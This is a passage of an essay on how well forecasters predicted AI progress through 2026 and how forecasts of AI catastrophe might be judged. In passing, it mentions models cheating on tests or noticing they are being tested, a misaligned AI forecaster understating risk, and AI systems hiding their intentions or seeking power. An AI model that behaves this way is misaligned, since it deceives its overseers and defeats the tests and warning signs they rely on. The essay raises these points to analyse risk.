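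Superforecasters' estimate for the end of 2026 was a little higher than the experts', and they expected AI to succeed at eight-hour tasks 80 percent of the time by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. Todd's description of superforecasters fits the 2022 tournament, but they seem to have learned from it by spring 2026.

Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026) supports his revenue figures, showing that the two companies' combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion in August.

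Todd also counts the use of AI at work among the things people underestimated. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7 percent. But Murphy and colleagues disclose that they had shown panelists a starting value of 2 percent, from an early version of a study whose authors later revised it to a range with a midpoint of 4.1 percent. Panelists who forecast 4 percent were therefore predicting that use would double, while it grew by only about 40 percent from the revised midpoint. Forecasters seem to have underestimated the level of use because the organisers gave them a starting value that was too low, and to have overestimated its growth.

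The five forecasts Todd scores cover benchmarks, revenue and use at work. They do not include another large survey, which gives a more mixed picture. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores forecasts that 421 people made around the end of 2024. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. They were nearly as close on a set of open-ended machine-learning problems. Their forecasts were too low for cybersecurity (62 percent against an actual 82) and computer use (60 against 72.6), but too high for fixing software faults (88 against 80.9).

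Unusually, half of these forecasters expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, so it isn't surprising that they did better than the average expert. Some also had new information. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that OpenAI's o3 model scored 24 percent on FrontierMath while the survey was still open. That was already above earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025, and later respondents gave much higher forecasts.

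People in this group who expected AI to surpass humans by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. A person can therefore predict next year's test scores correctly and still be wrong about when AI will be able to do everything, because that date depends on how well those scores measure general ability.

Todd's rule for company leaders fits some predictions but not others. Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code was wrong for the industry as a whole in 2025. But Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the head of Anthropic's coding product said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, so the forecast was only slightly early for Anthropic itself. Musk's prediction for 2025 was much further off. Most leaders' forecasts of human-level AI are for 2026 to 2029, so the most important predictions can't be checked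 yet.

### The forecast that failed by 28 years

According to Todd, the median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, but it took less than two years.

Forecasters were still cautious after AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts made by 277 experts in August and September. They put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or help substantially to solve one, at 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. They disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter of them putting the chance above 81 percent and another quarter below 30 percent.

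Even specialists had trouble keeping up with AI's progress. In January 2026 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who follows AI closely, judged that models were at about the level of contest problems. Alberto (2026), in *The Month AI Conquered Math*, notes that this assessment was obsolete by May, when an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, another long-standing problem, in July. In September OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. An AI solution to another of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, followed on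 20 November. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, thinks nothing like this has happened before in the history of science.

Todd had put the chance of a Millennium Prize solution by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. He had expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas, but the gap turned out to be small.

He had also misread how test scores rise. On a test where progress is steady, going from 2 to 4 percent can be as large an advance as going from 10 to 20, because each is a doubling. After a rise from 2 to 4 percent, three more doublings give 32 percent, while a forecaster who added two points each time would expect 10. The doubling has to stop as the score nears 100, but the forecast is already far too low by then.

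At least one prominent person, former Google head Eric Schmidt, predicted something like this in July 2025. Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but one prediction isn't enough to show that he is a reliable forecaster or that Marcus is an unreliable one.

The Olympiad, FrontierMath and the open problems all surprised forecasters in the same direction within about 18 months, which is hard to put down to bad luck. More likely, most people did not take seriously how fast AI improves at work that a computer can check. The Millennium result alone would be weak evidence that the experts forecast badly, since events with a 10 percent chance sometimes happen and a median of 2054 doesn't rule out 2026.

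Few fields have answers as easy to check as those in mathematics, so we can't assume that every other forecast is also 28 years too late.

### What changed more slowly

Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and they were right. A November 2025 research review by Murphy and colleagues found small effects on overall employment, with some evidence of less hiring for entry-level jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) reports that American economists were still largely sceptical in April, though they had started to take larger future effects more seriously. Many blamed high interest rates for rising unemployment among graduates.

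AI revenue has beaten nearly everyone's forecasts, but it is still too small to show up in American growth figures. The 421 forecasters in Epoch AI's analysis expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, and the companies had $30.4 billion. The American economy produces more than $30 trillion a year, and even $105 billion is only about a third of 1 percent of that, so AI revenue can triple in a year without a visible effect on growth. If it kept tripling every year, the effect would become visible within about three years.

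Businesses and consumers have adopted AI agents more slowly than some leaders promised. According to Observer, Perplexity and OpenAI launched web browsers with built-in agents in 2025 but struggled to attract users, and a trial that let shoppers buy from Walmart inside ChatGPT was disappointing. Walmart did better with an assistant in its own app, which about half of the app's users have tried. Agents were far more successful at coding and research. Altman's prediction that agents would join the workforce in 2025 came closest to being true for programmers.

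People who follow AI closely also overestimated how much other people would care about it. The median forecaster in Epoch AI's analysis predicted that 2 percent of Americans would call computers and technology the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The actual figure was about 0.6 percent.

Forecasts therefore need different corrections for different kinds of question. For progress over the next year or two on tasks with checkable answers, it makes sense to start from the recent trend and distrust forecasts well below it. But forecasters have been raising their estimates since 2025, so raising a new forecast by the size of past errors may correct it twice. Recent experience favours caution when predicting changes in ordinary workplaces.

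### From capability to catastrophe

Suppose someone in 2022 had trusted the tournament's superforecasters and experts equally. The superforecasters put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent and the experts put it at 3 percent, so this person's estimate would have been the average, about 1.7 percent. AI then won gold at the Olympiad, which the experts had thought 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters had. The person might now put 79 percent of their trust in the experts, which would raise the estimate to about 2.4 percent. Even trusting the experts completely would raise it only to 3 percent. This calculation favors the experts because it leaves out the climate questions, on which they did worse.

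People who dismissed the risk because they thought AI would stay weak for decades underestimated its abilities and have lost their main reason for doubt. But most of the superforecasters who estimated Carlsmith's premises did not rely on that reason. They already gave an 80 percent chance that AI systems capable of seeking power would be feasible by 2070, and raising that to 100 percent would move their overall estimate only from 1 to 1.25 percent. They mainly doubted how much damage such systems would do, and nobody has scored forecasts of that.

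Epoch AI's 421 forecasters answered three questions about OpenAI's own risk ratings, which are the closest thing to a scored forecast of danger. They gave a 60 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for cybersecurity in 2025, 65 percent for AI acting autonomously, and 30 percent for helping to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasters' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than if they had answered 50 percent each time, although they had predicted several benchmark scores almost exactly. Three questions are too few to show that danger is harder to predict than ability, but the results give no reason to assume that people who predict AI's abilities well can also predict its dangers well.

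Scoring rules are also least useful for rare disasters. If AI has not caused extinction by 2100, the superforecasters' forecast of 0.38 percent will have a Brier score of 0.00001 and the experts' 3 percent will have a score of 0.0009. The same two groups' scores on the Olympiad question differed by 0.12, more than a hundred times as much. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, conclude that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

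Skill at one kind of forecasting question may not carry over to another, even when the two look alike. AI programs now match or beat the best human forecasters at ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. But AI programs did significantly worse when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how a given election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. All but the first of Carlsmith's premises are conditional questions.

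## How can a forecast of catastrophe be judged in advance?

Nobody can yet show in advance whether 1 percent or 10 percent is the better forecast of an AI catastrophe. Researchers have developed partial substitutes for testing such forecasts, such as scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another's answers, but these mostly measure effort or consistency and can miss a mistake that everyone shares. Governments can still make some decisions without agreeing on a probability, because a cheap precaution can be worth taking at nearly every estimate that informed people give.

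### What a safe decade shows

Nobody will be left to score a forecast of extinction if it comes true. Survival would be only weak evidence about whether the risk had been 1 percent or 10, since survival was likely either way.

Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of catastrophe at 0.1 percent, another puts it at 1 percent, and an observer trusts them equally. The chance of ten safe years is 0.999¹⁰, or 99.0 percent, if the first is right, and 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4 percent, if the second is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when evidence arrives, then gives the observer's trust in the first forecaster after a safe decade:

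0.990 / (0.990 + 0.904) = 0.523

After a safe decade, trust in the first forecaster has moved from 50 percent to 52. At this rate, it would take about 325 safe years to reach 95 percent. Safe years count heavily against extreme forecasts. If the second forecaster had claimed a risk of 20 percent a year, the same decade would have raised trust in the first to 90 percent. But the calculation assumes a steady risk. If the danger comes only with much stronger AI, the safe years before then are even weaker evidence.

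A warning that people heed looks like a false alarm. Suppose an engineer estimates that a dam has a 30 percent chance of failing over the winter, the owners reinforce it, and it holds. The engineer may have been right, but the outcome is the same as if the dam had never been in danger.

Judging forecasters by the disasters they correctly predicted doesn't help. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) describes the "forecaster's dilemma", in which forecasts get outsized attention only after an extreme event such as the 2008 financial crisis. Someone who predicts calamity every year will then look more accurate than a skilled forecaster.

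### The case against using the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should ignore estimates of the chance of extinction from AI. They see only three ways for a forecaster to convince a sceptic: past cases, a theory, or a personal record of good forecasts. They reject past cases because nothing similar enough has happened.

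A theory can sometimes replace past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike that ended a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can estimate from them how often large ones occur. They can also calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. AI has no comparable theory, because the unknowns concern technology and government rather than physics. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) sets out conditions that a formal model would have to meet to inform the question, but by design leaves open which conditions would be sufficient.

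The remaining option is to judge the forecaster's record, but Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that exaggerating rare risks is undetectable in practice. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives an answer below 1 percent. They calculate that each would have to make about a trillion forecasts before the first had a 95 percent chance of getting the better Brier score.

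The figure of a trillion questions is misleading because it assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck hides the small difference in their skill. If they answer the same questions, about 80,000 are enough, and if every question is about an event with a true probability below 1 percent, about 800 are enough. Researchers can therefore identify forecasters who exaggerate rare risks in general. But that test requires hundreds of separate rare events, which AI takeover doesn't provide. A forecaster who was good at predicting floods and coups might still be wrong about AI, so the conclusion holds for AI takeover, the case Narayanan and Kapoor care about.

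They call the remaining estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers", and Hinton similarly calls all such figures gut feeling. The estimates vary widely, which fits that description. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 12 percent or more.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because scoring rules push an unsure forecaster towards the upper end of a range. This argument is weaker, because someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or practically zero will report about 0.5 percent, which is the right number for making a decision.

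Their political argument doesn't depend on any of this. They say that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions have to justify their numbers. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader objected that the uncertainty applies to both sides, and this seems right, because a claim about how restrictions would affect the risk is also a forecast.

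### Decisions contain forecasts anyway

Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, argues in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that decision-makers already rely on unstated forecasts. A government that lets a company train a powerful model without new safeguards is acting as if the risk were too small to justify them. Stating the forecast as a number lets other people challenge it. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that probabilities let people track who predicts AI progress well.

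An estimate can be useful even if its range is wide. Someone who puts the risk at between 0.1 and 20 percent can't say how much to spend on reducing it, but can reject any plan that makes sense only if the risk is one in a million or disaster is nearly certain.

This reply shows that governments can't avoid judging the risk, but not that they should trust anyone's figure or would use it well. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her estimate of 15 percent as techno-optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for a number about a thousand times smaller. *The Probability Conflation* (2023), by practitioners in risk and insurance, reports that decision-makers are usually not well equipped to handle probabilities. It also notes that the hedge funds with the best records were the most vulnerable in 2008; a good record in ordinary years can come from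 ignoring rare disasters.

Forecasters also have to state what response to the danger they are assuming. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay imagined a world certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid. The forecast risk of an impact would be about zero, but a government that cancelled its deflection programme for that reason would bring the danger back. Forecasters can predict an asteroid's path or the climate assuming that nobody responds. AI has no such natural baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable simply to sell them.

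In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a plan for following up the 2022 tournament, Morris (2023) proposes asking how likely a disaster is under each of several policies. Such questions can mislead. A forecaster might expect more COVID-19 deaths in a world with a mask mandate, even if masks work, because governments impose mandates when deaths are high. Asking people to assume the policy starts immediately, with everything else unchanged, removes this problem. But the world follows only one policy, so forecasts for the others can never be scored in the ordinary way.

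### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring rewards careful forecasting on questions that have no available answer. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with strong records into two teams and paying each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. A forecaster who expects the other team to research the question carefully has a good reason to do the same.

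An experiment with 1,284 people tested whether they would forecast as accurately when judged against skilled forecasters' predictions as when judged against real outcomes. They forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, about four weeks ahead. One group competed for prizes based on the real outcomes, a second competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third was told that accuracy wouldn't count. On the main measure, the group judged against superforecasters was as accurate as the group judged on outcomes, and both were more accurate than the third. On a measure that used the whole range of each forecast, the group judged against superforecasters did slightly worse than the group judged on outcomes.

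The experiment is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try. It is much weaker evidence that the method finds the truth about AI, because a little research really does improve a forecast of next month's oil price. The paper's own model shows where trouble could start. If a forecaster gives weight α to being right and weight π to matching the others, the best answer to submit is

submitted forecast = (α × own estimate + π × expected average of the others) / (α + π)

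When a prize rewards forecasters for matching each other, they can answer honestly and still do well if everyone's information errs at random around the truth, because each person's own estimate is also their best guess at what the others will say. In a field with two settled camps, these estimates can differ. A person who believes the risk is 10 percent, expects the others to say 1 percent, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth would submit 3.25 percent.

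Karger and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters might shade their answers in this way, be lazy, collude, or leave out facts that the other team won't know. Their remedy for shading is to recruit people with such good records that nobody expects them to be biased. This helps less with AI, where part of the dispute is over whether those records mean anything. Narayanan and Kapoor add that published medians now give everyone an easy number to copy, so forecasters in later tournaments could converge without having learned anything.

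*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the participants in the 2022 tournament who were best at predicting other people's views gave lower estimates of the risk. They may have had better judgement, or they may have found a common view easier to predict because they already held it.

### Questions with nearer answers

Another approach is to find events in the next few years that should change the long-run estimate. The tournament's short-term questions mostly failed at this. Morris reports that experts and superforecasters often agreed about the near future while disagreeing strongly about extinction, so the answers couldn't show who was right.

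In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for better questions by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters. They asked each person which plausible events would greatly change their estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100, then turned the answers into 75 questions with precise rules for settling them. Eight forecasters, nearly all of them official superforecasters, estimated how likely each event was and how the outcome would change their estimate of the extinction risk.

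The value of a question depends on both numbers. Take a forecaster who puts extinction at 1 percent, gives a major AI disaster a 5 percent chance, and would raise the estimate to 10 percent if it happened. To be consistent, the forecaster must lower the estimate to about 0.53 percent if it doesn't, because 5 percent of 10 plus 95 percent of 0.53 equals 1. One standard formula for the value of information is

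value = H(p) − q × H(p₁) − (1 − q) × H(p₀)

Here H measures uncertainty, p is the present estimate, q is the chance of the event, and p₁ and p₀ are the estimates after a yes and after a no, respectively. In this example, learning the answer would remove about 15 percent of the forecaster's uncertainty on average, although the estimate would most likely change only slightly.

Real questions scored lower. The best one, which asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and meet an ineffective response, scored 6.3 percent of the maximum. The best of ten popular questions from forecasting sites scored 0.28 percent. Among questions to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The comparison is unfair to the popular questions, since the sites don't choose questions for this purpose, and it relies on quick guesses about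 remote events by only eight people. The scores also depend on people's statements about what would change their minds, and the 2023 debate between sceptics and worried experts gave reason to doubt such statements.

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) replaced those guesses with market prices. For each of 293 questions on the prediction market Polymarket, eight AI models proposed a nearer question that would have an answer within a 30-day window. The score was how far the market moved when the answer came. The best models tested, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, only narrowly beat a baseline that used random timing. Newer models will probably do better, because scores closely tracked general ability. But this check can't extend to extinction itself, because nobody could collect on a bet that it would happen, so the market price would mean very little.

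### Consistency and very small numbers

Researchers can test whether a person's forecasts are consistent with each other before any of the outcomes are known. Someone who gives AGI a 60 percent chance this century, and catastrophe a 20 percent chance if AGI arrives, can't consistently put catastrophe at 5 percent, because the first two forecasts imply at least 12 percent. Psychologists have studied whether such coherence identifies better forecasters, and *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024) cites work on this by Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein.

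The test can show that a person's answers are inconsistent, but not which answer is wrong. People who are certain of doom and people who are certain of safety can both be consistent.

Very small probabilities are also hard to estimate. Morris says people tend to treat a remote risk as zero until someone asks about it, and then overrate it. The wording of the question can change their answers greatly, as it did when the tournament's organisers asked members of the public for "1 in X". Morris suggests asking whether a risk is greater or smaller than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning. One reader suggested having people choose a power of ten first and then narrow it down. Another pointed out that the tournament counted extinction only if fewer than 5,000 people survived, a loss of 99.99994 percent of the population. Many forecasters may have pictured a loss of 99 percent, so asking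 about several sizes of disaster might lower the estimates for the largest.

Morris also proposes testing forecasters in simulated worlds where the organisers know the true probabilities. That would show whether people can tell one in a thousand from one in a million when they have the relevant facts, which they mostly lack with AI. When forecasters compare a risk with a familiar one that is tiny, the comparison may bias their estimates downwards.

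### Can AI forecasters settle it?

AI systems can now do much of this work quickly. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a summer 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes asking one for the chance that respiratory infections in the United States would fall by half by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8, and put the chance at 7 percent, citing 212 sources. A second system estimated 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster estimated 5 to 10 percent.

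There is disagreement about how well AI systems forecast. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024. In February 2026 superforecasters still led, but they expected AI to surpass their 2024 results by 2028, earlier than other experts did. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* replies that many of them thought this would mean little. The AI systems answer different questions from the ones people answered in 2024, many questions reward access to data on weather, sport or finance, and new systems can try every two weeks, so one could succeed by luck. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and has an interest in this conclusion, but its points about the benchmark's design are sound.

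Live contests are more convincing but noisy. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which had about fifty questions, people took the top two places and an AI system came third. Partway through the summer contest, the same system was in 40th place. Tests on past events avoid the wait but risk revealing the answer. Dai and colleagues avoided ordinary search engines because people can update a web page after an event without changing its date. Still, the trend makes believable Astral Codex Ten's later verdict that AI forecasters match human ones on ordinary questions.

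Parity wouldn't settle whether forecasts of takeover can be trusted. The three answers about respiratory infections agree closely, but nobody will know whether they are right until 2040, and all three may have relied on the same kind of evidence. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a review by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser that found no good data on whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones. The same uncertainty applies to AI systems that earn their reputation on questions lasting weeks. Unlike human forecasters, a misaligned system would also have a reason to report that misaligned systems are harmless.

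### Acting without an agreed number

Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that a single probability hides how much of it comes from ignorance. For example, a six-sided die might have three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the chance of rolling a star is at least one in six, which Lohn calls Belief. Up to four sides could have a star, so the highest possible chance, called Plausibility, is four in six. A person asked for a single probability might reasonably say one in three.

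The same distinction applies to experts. An expert who gives catastrophe a 25 percent chance may have strong evidence on both sides, or may have almost none and think that nearly anything could happen. A government might respond to the first case with precautions and to the second with research. Lohn therefore suggests also asking experts how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

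Lohn admits that the answers are still guesses, and combining them requires a choice of method. Two independent experts might be 15 and 20 percent certain of catastrophe. If they assign the remaining 85 and 80 percent to "don't know", their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32 percent. If they assign the remainder to "no catastrophe", it is 3 or 4 percent, depending on the rule used to combine their answers. The two extra questions make a disagreement easier to understand, but they don't produce a number that a sceptic would have to accept.

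Companies can also tie safeguards to what their models can do. A company might promise that once a model can break into a defended network, nobody will use it without monitoring that can stop it. Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research is one such rule. People who disagree about the chance of takeover can still agree to a rule like this. However, it depends on an accurate test, and models now cheat on tests or notice that they are being tested. Models can also gain an ability before the safeguards are ready. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to get through its hardest network, but two did.

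Deciding how much ability is too much still requires a forecast, because it depends on how dangerous that ability seems. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines the structured arguments that developers make for a system's safety. Such an argument may need an estimate of how likely executives are to shut a system down in an emergency, given what they would lose by doing so. The paper suggests asking a panel of experts in repeated rounds, which makes the estimate easier to reproduce, though it still rests on the experts' judgement.

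A third possibility is to agree on warning signs, and how to respond to them, before they appear. McCaslin and colleagues give precise examples. One is that by 2030 AI systems in some country freeze assets belonging to at least 1 percent of the population for more than a year, or stop at least 5 percent of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Another, similar to a question from the 2023 debate, is that by 2050 developers have to disable an AI system costing more than $5 million after it seeks power.

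The Hugging Face attack may already have produced the second sign, but nobody had agreed on how to respond to it. Even a firm agreement would fail against an AI system that hid its intentions until it could win, and a period without warning signs might then falsely reassure people.

The last approach compares the cost of acting too early with the cost of acting too late. In its simplest form, a precaution is worth taking if

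chance of catastrophe > cost of the precaution / (loss from catastrophe × share of the risk removed)

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output. External testing that cost $10 billion and removed a tenth of the risk would be worth it if the risk were above 0.1 percent. A long halt that cost $5 trillion and removed half the risk would be worth it only if the risk were above 10 percent. The sceptics in the 2023 debate ended with an estimate of 0.12 percent, and the worried group with 20 percent. On these figures, both groups should want the testing, but only the worried group should want the halt.

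This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. But the share of the risk that a policy would remove must also be forecast, and in this example the sceptics would no longer support testing if it removed 8 percent of the risk instead of 10. People can also disagree about the size of the loss. If it includes everyone who might ever live, almost any probability justifies almost any sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment justifies believing in God.

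Delaying AI also harms people, such as patients who would have lived if AI had found a treatment sooner. But governments can lift a halt that proves unnecessary, while extinction is irreversible, which is a good reason to lean towards acting early when the expected harms of acting and waiting are otherwise close. It is also a reason to go beyond the measures that everyone accepts, because a precaution mild enough for the sceptics to accept could be far too weak if the worried group is right.
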